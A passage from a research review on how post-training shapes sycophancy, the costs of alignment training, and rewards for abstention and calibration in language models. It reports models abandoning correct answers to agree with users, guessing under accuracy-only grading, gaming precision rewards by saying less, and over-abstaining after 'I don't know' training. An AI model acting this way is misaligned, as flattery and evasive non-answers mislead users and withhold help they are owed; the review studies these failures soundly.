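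Other early results were also mixed. Sharma and colleagues tracked a second Anthropic model through reinforcement learning. Its feedback became more biased and it more often went along with answers that users suggested, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend.

Open models now let researchers test every stage of training. Yang and colleagues' tests included Perez's opinion questions, as well as factual questions on which a user disputes a correct answer.

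| Model | Agrees with user's opinion: base → after supervised training | Gives up a correct answer: base → after supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% → 91.8% | 65.9% → 53.4% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% → 79.6% | 78.4% → 60.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% → 84.8% | 59.0% → 50.9% |

These base models agreed with users' opinions far more often than OpenAI's had. They also gave up correct answers more often than they did after supervised training, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly keep their answers.

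Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from what the user says. Yao and colleagues' bare objection was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", with no reason or alternative answer. Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, which included justifications and citations. A base model that changes its answer after reading a citation may be treating it as evidence rather than giving in to the user's displeasure.

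Yao and colleagues also separate how strongly a claim influences a model from how strongly the model favoured its original answer. Suppose the correct answer leads a wrong one by 1 point of log-odds. A user's suggestion that moves the model 1.5 points towards the wrong answer will change its response. If post-training raises the lead to 4 points, the same 1.5-point shift will no longer do so. A test that counts only changed answers would then show less sycophancy, even though the user's opinion influences the model as much as before. In the models they tested, post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times larger.

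By this measure, claims in the prompt already influenced every base model, and a professor's claims did so more than an unreliable stranger's. Some of this influence is hardly deference, since just mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing it. Post-training mostly preserved the order of influence among these sources, but it added a tendency to drop an answer once the user objected. This tendency was already present after supervised training, and in Tülu 3 the preference stage then reduced it.

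In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about claims in the prompt. They tested five model families with seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a suggested answer or a false fact. Four of the base models switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one less than 5% as often as their post-trained versions. The Llama 3.1 base model switched 11 times, while its post-trained version switched about 5,950 times. Yao and colleagues found instead that base models changed their answers more often than post-trained ones when a suggestion came before the question. The answer still depends heavily on the test, and the two teams' different prompts and cues may explain the conflict.

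Qwen2.5 was the exception in Gupta and colleagues' study. Its base model switched about one and a half times as often as its post-trained version. Its developers had used earlier Qwen chatbots to filter its training text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be the reason, though they couldn't test it. If they are right, a base model can acquire behavior that an earlier chatbot learned in post-training. Sycophancy that appears before a model's own preference stage may then still come partly from human ratings of earlier models.

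*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) is the largest survey so far, covering 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of development. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict on a short moral story themselves, had a user disagree, and measured how much more often the model changed the verdict than after a neutral remark. In OLMo 3, this measure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining. In another model, Apertus, it stayed low until supervised training. From base model to release, the measure typically changed by only 0.11, rising in some models and falling in others.

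Post-training had a much larger effect on which questions a model gave way on. For Tülu 3, the version saved after the preference stage predicted the released model's weak points well, while other models trained from the same base predicted them poorly. Huang and Cai conclude that preference training can change where a model is vulnerable even if its average score hardly moves. The researchers wrote the verdict that the model was defending, so the results may overstate how readily it would abandon an answer of its own.

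Research on models' internal activity also points to early origins. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 developed patterns of activity corresponding to character traits within the first 0.22% of its pretraining. Researchers could still use those early patterns to steer the finished assistant. However, a model can represent a trait without showing it, so these results don't establish how sycophantic base models are.

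Yang and colleagues used a similar pattern, associated with sycophancy, to score the training data. In two of the three model families, preference data scored about as high on average as supervised data. But there was far more supervised data, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model were supervised. These scores suggest that improving only the ratings would leave much of the problem in place, though the researchers warn that the scores don't prove causation.

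### Observations that would decide

The competing explanations predict different results from experiments that developers could run.

| Claim | Test | Expected result if the claim is right | Expected result if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters see too little | Give raters sources or outcomes, and change nothing else | False answers win much less often | False answers win as often as before |
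| People also want comfort | Tell raters which answer is false, then ask which they prefer | Many still choose the false one | Nearly all choose the true one |
| Competition rewards flattery | Track sycophancy and user numbers across companies for several years | More sycophantic models gain users, and rivals follow | Sycophancy brings no lasting gain |
| Earlier training is the main source | Give the same preference training to models whose supervised data differed only in sycophancy | The finished models differ about as much as they did before | Preference training makes them alike |

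Testing whether raters favor comfortable answers requires questions where the truth is unwelcome, because raters have no reason to prefer a falsehood about the capital of Australia. Testing whether they lack information requires tasks of increasing difficulty. If raters lack only time and tools, providing these should keep narrowing the gap between approval and accuracy even as tasks get harder. If some of the limit is fundamental, as Casper and colleagues argue, the benefit should shrink and eventually disappear as tasks exceed what anyone can check.

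## The alignment tax: what it means, what has been measured and whether it is necessary

Making a model more truthful may also make it worse at mathematics, slower to build or less appealing to customers. Researchers have used "alignment tax" for all of these drawbacks, so a figure for the tax means little unless readers know which drawback it measures and which model serves as the comparison.

### From extra time to lost ability

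The idea of an alignment tax began as a claim about development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that a safe advanced AI needs extra code and testing, and that its builders can't always take the fastest route. The Arbital page that carries the essay proposes that a careful project would take at least 50% longer than a reckless one, or two years longer, even if both had the same ideas and similar computing power.

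The earliest quotation in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons. He credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* page, Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax are to get developers to pay it or to reduce it by making algorithms easier to align.

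LessWrong's *alignment tax* page counts developers' time, computing power and lost performance as forms of the tax. At one extreme, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the other, alignment eliminates all of the system's performance, so developers can only deploy an unaligned system or none at all.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separated lost performance from the money spent on researchers, raters and computing, and from the time needed to align a pretrained model. He guessed that InstructGPT had cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could do the alignment work in three.

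Leike proposed measuring lost performance by how much extra computing the aligned model needs to regain its old score. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%. Leike's post gives 40% for this case, a figure that counts the original answer as extra.

Customers may also leave a model whose capabilities haven't declined. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which became more widely used. Leike calls this a performance tax because the safeguards also blocked some legitimate uses, though he notes that the products differed in other ways. Customers whose legitimate uses are blocked lose something useful, unlike those who merely like a model less because it flatters them less.

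### A prompt that cost large models almost nothing

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made one of the first measurements of the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wrote a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and placed it before the input to models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The prompt made models better at choosing well-behaved responses, and the improvement grew with model size.

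To test for an alignment tax, the researchers gave versions of the models trained on Python code a set of programming problems, with and without the prompt. Small models generally did worse with the prompt, presumably because it confused them, while larger models did about equally well with or without it. In a literature review in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reports that the drop in performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, did not depend on model size.

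Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't make the model permanently forget anything. It also achieves less than training might. Askell and colleagues warned that prompting may produce only an imitation of honesty, such as an assistant that falsely implies it can book a flight. A low alignment tax from prompting is therefore weak evidence that the tax would also be low for making a model reliably honest.

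### RLHF and forgotten skills

Ouyang and colleagues applied the term "alignment tax" to RLHF in 2022. After this training, InstructGPT did worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation. The researchers wanted to avoid such losses because a tax "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable".

Their remedy was to keep the model practising its original task. In simplified form, training then maximised

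expected reward − penalty for drift + γ · (average log-probability of ordinary text)

The last term rewards the model for predicting text from its pretraining data, and γ sets the term's weight. The KL penalty alone gives weaker protection because it measures drift in the model's answers to the training prompts. If those prompts rarely ask for a translation, the model can get worse at translating without much penalty. Predicting pretraining text exercises a much wider range of skills. Adding the term reversed most of the losses, but not all.

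Later in 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that whether RLHF raised or lowered scores depended on model size. According to Canale's summary, it lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. The gain appeared on questions asked without worked examples, so part of it may have come from better interpretation of the questions.

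In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024), Yong Lin and colleagues measured how much task performance each method kept for a given gain in reward. Averaging the weights of the models from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off, and Lin's team improved it further by varying the mix across layers. Hu and colleagues later used weight averaging to recover calibration, whose loss they counted as part of the tax.

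These remedies suggest that much of the early tax was forgetting. If a model can regain its translation skills and remain a good assistant, the two aims didn't conflict, and the original training had failed to protect the skill. The remaining losses could reflect a real conflict or an imperfect remedy.

### Protecting other skills during safety training

Recent studies mostly examine a different kind of alignment, training models to refuse harmful requests. According to Young's *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (2026), *Safety Tax* (Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training damaged reasoning more than other abilities in models that write out their reasoning.

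Two methods published in 2026 try to prevent such damage at each step of training. A training step follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights changes the objective fastest. Both methods find the directions that matter for general skills and remove them from the safety update.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, did this for reinforcement learning. Their method, NSPO, restricts safety updates to the null space of general tasks, the directions that should leave performance on those tasks unchanged. It needed only 40% of the safety judgements in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset, and no large supply of general examples. Niu and colleagues report no loss of accuracy in mathematics, coding or following instructions. Young describes their results less favourably, reporting losses below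 1% on most tests but exceptions in mathematics and coding.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, used a similar method, OGPSA, for supervised training and DPO. They calculate a gradient on a few hundred examples of the skills they want to keep, then subtract the part of the safety gradient that points along it:

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the safety gradient, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the gradients of the protected skills. Suppose a model has only two weights, the safety gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and the protected direction is (1, 0). The subtraction leaves (0, 0.8). A small step along this direction doesn't affect the protected skill, and it improves safety 64% as fast as the original step would. The protected directions shift as the model changes, so the method recalculates them every few steps.

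The researchers trained two released assistants, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 10,000 examples derived from PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared plain supervised training with their projection method and with mixing in 10,000 general examples. Qwen's results are below, and higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | Before | Plain safety training | General data added | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
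| Resisting harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 44.8 | 90.5 | 70.4 | 87.4 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.0 | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 57.3 | 53.4 | 63.0 |
| Adversarially worded language tasks (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 69.5 | 75.4 | 69.7 |

Projection kept most of the safety gain and nearly all of the ability to follow instructions, but it hardly helped with adversarial wording. The loss in following instructions was larger in Llama, whose score fell from 67.3 to 57.1 after plain training and to 60.3 with projection.

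The study's summary figure is misleading. It averages the percentage changes across ten tests, and it rises from 33.9% with plain training to 39.1% with projection. This advantage comes entirely from SimpleQA, where a change from 0.8 to 3.6 is small in points but large as a percentage. Without that test, plain training has the higher average, 46% against 42%, mainly because it produced larger safety gains. Sun and colleagues themselves advise reading the separate scores, which support the narrower claim that projection protects some skills but leads to slightly smaller safety gains.

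Projection also took longer than plain training (2 hours 56 minutes compared with 1 hour 49 minutes), so the developer avoids some lost performance by spending more time on training. Mixing in general data took over four hours.

The evidence from these smaller models is mixed on whether larger models would avoid the problem, as Bai's finding might suggest. Plain safety training cut SimpleQA scores by 87% in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 75% in one with 3 billion and 76% in one with 7 billion. Instruction following declined most in the smallest model and least in the 3-billion model. Sun and colleagues didn't test models above the size at which Bai's team saw the tax turn into a gain.

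### What refusal training can show about honesty

The same mechanism should apply to training for honesty as to training for refusal. Any further training changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, whether the aim is to stop it explaining how to make a weapon or inventing a reference. Retraining on old material, weight averaging and projection don't depend on that aim.

The size of the tax doesn't carry over from refusal training to honesty training, because the two teach different behaviors. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold answers, and a model that refuses too broadly will turn down harmless test questions and be marked wrong. Honesty training usually teaches a model to report what it knows, which may draw on the same abilities as a knowledge test. When it teaches abstention, though, it can also make the model withhold correct answers.

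A lower SimpleQA score is hard to interpret. Qwen answered about one question in 30 correctly before safety training and one in 127 afterwards. The training may have erased some of the model's knowledge, or made it less likely to give answers it could still produce. If the model replaced many wrong answers with "I don't know", it may even have become more honest. Counting only correct answers can't distinguish these cases, so a study of honesty also has to count wrong answers and abstentions.

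The amount of factual accuracy preserved also depends on which examples are used to decide what to protect. In Sun and colleagues' DPO experiments, plain training cut Qwen's SimpleQA score from 3.33 to 1.57. The score was 1.94 with protection for a direction calculated from helpful conversations, 3.17 with one calculated from HaluEval, a dataset about made-up answers, and 3.35 with both. A developer who measures only helpfulness could therefore lose factual accuracy without noticing, even with a method designed to prevent forgetting.

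### Safety and ability as directions

Young offers a geometric theory of when such losses are unavoidable. A language model represents each input as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The theory assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each ability to another, and that moving the point along a direction improves the corresponding trait. Alignment moves the point a limited distance, B, which represents the KL penalty's limit on drift.

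Let α be the angle between the safety direction and one ability's direction. If ability changes by ΔC, the largest possible safety gain is

ΔS = ΔC · cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²)

The formula follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Moving ΔC along the ability direction leaves √(B² − ΔC²) for movement at right angles to it. The first movement contributes to safety in proportion to cos α, and the second in proportion to sin α.

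If the budget B is 1 and all of it goes to safety, the point moves along the safety direction and ability changes by cos α. When α is 120°, ability falls by 0.5. When α is 60°, ability rises by 0.5, so the model becomes both safer and more able.

Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the abilities. For a single ability, this is cos² α, which is 0.25 whether cos α is 0.5 or −0.5. A tax rate of 0.25 can therefore accompany either a loss in that ability or an equally large gain.

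| Angle | Change in ability when safety is highest | Safety gain with ability held fixed | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The rate does correctly show how much safety a developer gives up by holding ability fixed. With ability fixed, the maximum safety is B√(1 − τ), where τ is the tax rate. This equals 0.87 at both 60° and 120°. But at 60° a developer has no reason to hold ability fixed, since letting it rise also allows more safety. Projection methods have this weakness because they remove movement along a protected direction whether it would harm or improve the skill.

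Young sometimes drops the sign in the interpretation too. The paper describes an angle near 0° as the hard case, in which every safety gain reduces ability by nearly as much. But by the paper's own formula, safety and ability rise together at 0°, and the hard case is 180°. Young acknowledges in another result that improving an ability can "subsidise" safety when the directions agree.

The paper also claims that protecting an ability can improve the trade-off between two safety aims, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, but its proof measures each gain as a share of the largest gain still possible once the ability is held fixed. In absolute terms, holding the ability fixed only removes options, so it can't make a better combination of gains available.

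### The part that scale removes

Young splits the tax rate into two parts:

τ = τ₀ + R(d)

R(d) is the overlap that arises because a model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, d, so unrelated features can't all be at right angles. If their directions are random, the squared overlap between safety and any one unrelated ability averages 1/d, and m unrelated abilities contribute about m/d in total. With 100 abilities, that is 0.1 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 10,000. This part of the overlap shrinks toward zero as d grows, unless m grows as fast as d.

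The other part, τ₀, comes from the tasks themselves and remains at any model size. Young's example is persuasive writing, which, like manipulation, requires a writer to model the reader's beliefs, choose an emotional framing and anticipate objections. Training against manipulation may therefore always affect persuasion. If the overlap between safety and one ability is 0.3, τ₀ is 0.09. With the 100 unrelated abilities included, the tax rate would fall from about 0.19 to 0.10 as the model grew from 1,000 to 10,000 dimensions, but never below 0.09.

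τ₀ is also a sum of squares, so it counts overlap that helps an ability as well as overlap that harms it. Young suggests plotting each ability's tax rate against model size and treating a plateau as a fundamental trade-off. A plateau would show that safety and the ability are related, but a researcher would still need the sign of the overlap to know whether safety reduces the ability. This could easily matter for honesty, since a model that tracks its own uncertainty might also catch more of its own mistakes.

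Young reports no experiments on real models. The paper argues that several published results fit the theory but doesn't present them as evidence, since many other theories would also fit them. One such result is that low-rank training, which restricts an update to a few directions, kept abilities within 1% of their original level. Young calculates that such an update should disturb a typical ability by about 0.2%. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, however, low-rank training lowered Qwen's score for following instructions from 64.3 to 51.4, a larger drop than ordinary training caused. Evidently, an update restricted to a few directions can still do a lot of damage if they are the wrong ones.

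The theory also describes only small changes, and the directions may shift during longer training. It takes the safety direction as given, so if a developer has found a direction for sounding honest rather than being honest, the formula gives the alignment tax for sounding honest.

### The argument for a negative tax

Some alignment researchers argue that the tax can be negative, meaning that good behaviour makes a model more capable. Their main example is RLHF, which companies adopted because it made models more useful, and which also made them less toxic. If more safety techniques had this property, developers would use them for commercial reasons.

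Early evidence gives this some support. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of a similar size. Human evaluators preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 prompted with examples. Bai's team found that their larger models scored higher on tests after RLHF.

Preference tests are the weaker half of this evidence. RLHF trains a model to produce answers people prefer, so a win partly confirms that the training worked. It need not mean that answers are more often correct, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments. A base model that ignores instructions will score poorly on both helpfulness and alignment, and teaching it to follow them raises both scores without necessarily adding new abilities.

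Critics also object to the comparison with a base model. RLHF usually teaches several things together, and gains from some can hide losses from others. In an invented example, a base model scores 50 on a test, the same model trained only for helpfulness scores 70, and one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness scores 66. The full training has a negative tax of 16 points relative to the base model, but a positive tax of 4 relative to the helpfulness-only model, which a competitor could build. The second figure matters more to a company deciding whether to include harmlessness training. Leike makes the related point that the preference for InstructGPT doesn't account for the tax from content restrictions.

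A further objection is that the same technique can help developers build both safe and dangerous systems. They can use human feedback to train a model that detects scams or one that writes more convincing scams. Even if the technique improves every model trained with it, a safe system might still be harder to build than a dangerous one, which is the gap that Yudkowsky and Christiano had in mind. Human feedback can also teach a model to avoid only the faults that raters recognise, so the gain in alignment may be smaller than it appears.

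These objections mean that a negative tax for RLHF as a whole is weak evidence about how any one part of it, such as honesty, affects ability. They don't show that a tax is always necessary, and Bai's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that every improvement in behaviour reduces ability.

### Comparing costs at the same level of safety

Even when a tax has the correct sign, it is hard to compare across methods that reach different levels of safety. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, adding general data preserved SimpleQA scores, but resistance to harmful requests improved less than 60% as much as it did with plain training. Projection also ended slightly less safe than plain training. Both methods may have reduced the tax partly by producing less alignment.

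Canale proposes fixing a safety target first and then measuring how much ability each model loses in reaching it. The loss could be expressed as a drop in test scores or as the reduction in pretraining compute that would cause the same drop. Canale allows negative values, since alignment sometimes improves ability.

Canale's own experiments took a simpler measurement, the effort needed to reach a target. The model for it is

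B(N) = a · N^α

where B is now the computing needed for correction, N is the model's size, and α (no longer an angle) shows how fast the effort grows. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than the model.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. One measured the computing needed to reduce false answers to 10% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The estimate of α was −0.05, so a model 144 times as large needed roughly the same total computing. For stated inclinations such as seeking power, α was 0.48, which implies about 11 times the computing for the same increase in size. The results for sycophancy were too uncertain to classify.

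The largest models were already more truthful before any correction, giving false answers 12% of the time, compared with 53% for the smallest. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own error rate, α rose to 0.57, and the uncertainty was too large to tell whether effort grew more slowly than size. The test also offered only two answers to each question, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the format.

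A run counted as successful only if the model's MMLU score stayed within 2 points of its starting value. The smallest model failed this condition or missed the target in five of its six runs on truthfulness and inclinations. The condition limits how much general knowledge a model can lose in a successful run, but it doesn't measure the loss of ability at a fixed target, and it wouldn't detect damage to skills that MMLU doesn't test.

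Canale's full proposal also limits how often a model may refuse harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would meet almost any safety target. An honesty target would need a similar limit on how often the model may decline questions it could have answered correctly.

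## Rewarding correct answers and admitted uncertainty

Replacing human ratings with a check against the facts doesn't by itself stop a model from making things up. If a right answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, a model that doesn't know the answer can only score by guessing, so it has no reason to say "I don't know." In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of grading is a main reason models still invent facts after post-training.

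### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while an abstention has none. Under this grading, abstaining is never the best response, however uncertain the model is.

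Some of these errors start in pretraining, because a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from the rest of the text. By Kalai and colleagues' analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers compare their models on tests that discourage it. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though its scoring guide may still rank an abstention below a fair answer containing made-up facts. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still improves the expected score when the search finds nothing.

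This establishes the incentive but not how much of the problem it causes. Training experiments that change only the reward can measure that.

### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and an abstention earns 0. A model with probability p of being right expects

p − k(1 − p)

from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With k = 3 the bar is 75%, and with k = 9 it is 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% bar, but its own formula gives 3.) Ordinary accuracy grading has k = 0, so any guess is worth making.

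Some exams, such as India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues want existing AI tests to adopt them and to state the confidence threshold in each question. Otherwise, whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher could depend on an undisclosed penalty.

The rule only helps a model that can estimate how likely it is to be right, and post-training often damages that ability. With k = 3, a model that is 90% confident on questions it gets right half the time would answer them all and lose an average of 1 point per question.

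### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned this scoring rule into a training reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Their algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An abstention scores above the average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, so the model learns to abstain on questions it would usually get wrong. If abstentions and wrong answers both score −1, GRPO treats them the same.

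The researchers trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. Their truthfulness score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table shows CRAG results for Llama 3.1 8B, which could consult retrieved web pages and was told to say "I don't know" when unsure.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
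|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Supervised training on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% | 13.1 |
| +1 for right, −1 for anything else | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

TruthRL more than halved the number of wrong answers and raised the number of right ones. But compared with training for accuracy alone, it gave 7.8 points fewer right answers and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones, averaged over the four sets of questions. The answers it withheld would therefore have been right only about a fifth of the time, well below its reward's 50% threshold.

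Without web pages, the trained models were less accurate than even the untrained ones. Llama's average accuracy fell from 32.1% to 31.0%, while its wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell from 22.7% to 18.6% and wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with retrieval, accuracy stayed at about 51% and wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%.

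A developer can change how confident a model must be to answer by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is *a*, answering has the higher expected reward when *p* is greater than (*a* + *k*)/(1 + *k*), so with *k* = 1, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 set the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. Wei and colleagues tried all three on CRAG. As the threshold rose, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and right answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. They conclude that 0 is best, but their truthfulness score also values an abstention at 0, which favours that setting. If an abstention were worth half a point to users, a reward of 0.5 would score highest, with 51.6 against 49.2 for a reward of 0. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the abstention reward controls this trade-off, and that moderate values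 reduce errors with little loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

The team used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to test ability outside factual questions. Llama's accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. GSM8K does not test coding or instruction following.

### Models that stop answering

Rewarding a model for abstaining can make it abstain too often. When Wei and colleagues replaced the AI model that marked answers with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on nearly every question and answered the few others incorrectly. A rigid rule can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording, which makes abstaining the safe choice.

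*KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" that can occur even with good marking. Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Any reward that ranks abstaining above being wrong pushes the model towards abstaining, even on questions it could have learned to answer. Once every sampled reply is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, so they give the model no incentive to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse in training that penalises errors.

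One remedy is to make the reward for abstaining depend on the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, sets this reward at roughly 1 minus the model's estimated chance of success, so the reward is small on easy questions. It also penalizes the model if it starts refusing too much.

Supervised training on "I don't know" can do more damage than training with a reward. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, which finds factual questions a model can't answer and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. The resulting Llama model abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K math problems, including many it could previously solve, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. Refusals can also spread too little. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models that had learned to refuse instead of giving one kind of made-up answer did so only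 28% of the time for another kind.

### A reward for stated confidence

Abstention forces a yes-or-no decision on the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model answer every question and state its confidence, q, from 0 to 1. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer given with 20% confidence earns only −0.04. A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 20%, so false modesty costs the model too.

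If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is exactly p, and the expected reward is then p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty for miscalibration, like the one used in text prediction, lacks this property. Under that penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, which is less than the 0 the model would earn for a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence.

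The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be uncertain. They compared their reward with a reward for correctness alone.

| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
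|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about a point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. On the other tests, it raised accuracy slightly and cut calibration error by more than half, to 0.21, which is still high. When the team trained on mathematics instead, the model solved 72.7% of problems with the calibration term and 72.9% without it, and the term reduced its calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. On five tests outside mathematics, the model trained with the term was 1.6 points less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. None of the tests covered code or instruction following.

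One variant did lose accuracy outside mathematics, scoring 43.8% against the base model's 47.8%. Before the mathematics training, Damani and colleagues had given it 500 supervised examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This variant was the best calibrated of all, but they suspect that the supervised step erased some of its earlier learning.

The method also makes answers longer. On HotpotQA, the model averaged 249 tokens per answer, compared with 92 for the correctness-only model, because it discussed its own uncertainty. Telling it to skip that discussion cut the length to 113 tokens and raised the calibration error only to 0.09, so most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the discussion.

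### Long answers and the temptation to say less

A biography contains dozens of claims, some true and some false. If the reward is precision, the share of claims that are true, a model can raise its score by making only the few claims it has the highest confidence in, or by making statements too vague to be wrong.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* counters this with two additional terms. With F true claims out of T, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses the reward

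F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0)

The second term rewards detail, and an AI judge decides the third. Suppose one answer makes three claims, all true, and another makes twelve, nine of them true. The short answer scores higher on the first term alone, 0.75 to 0.69. Adding the second term with λ = 0.1 puts the long answer ahead, 0.92 to 0.89. The detail bonus is therefore risky, because it can favor an answer with three false claims over one with none.

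Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a coarser rule. Their system retrieves web pages related to the question, and another model checks the whole answer against them. The answer scores 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so one false claim can reduce the score to 0 even if the other claims are true. An abstention also scores 1 because it contradicts nothing.

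By itself, this rule gives the model an even stronger incentive to say less. The KL penalty counters this incentive. When the penalty was too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative answers, and tripling it prevented this. In the main run with Qwen3-8B, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of true claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in false claims.

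The same team has the best evidence that such a model withholds facts rather than forgetting them. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, the trained model abstained 55.2% of the time, and its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. When the researchers made it answer every question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. Users lost a few correct answers when the model abstained, but a developer who wanted best guesses could get them back by asking the model to answer every question.

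### Mathematics, code and instructions before and after

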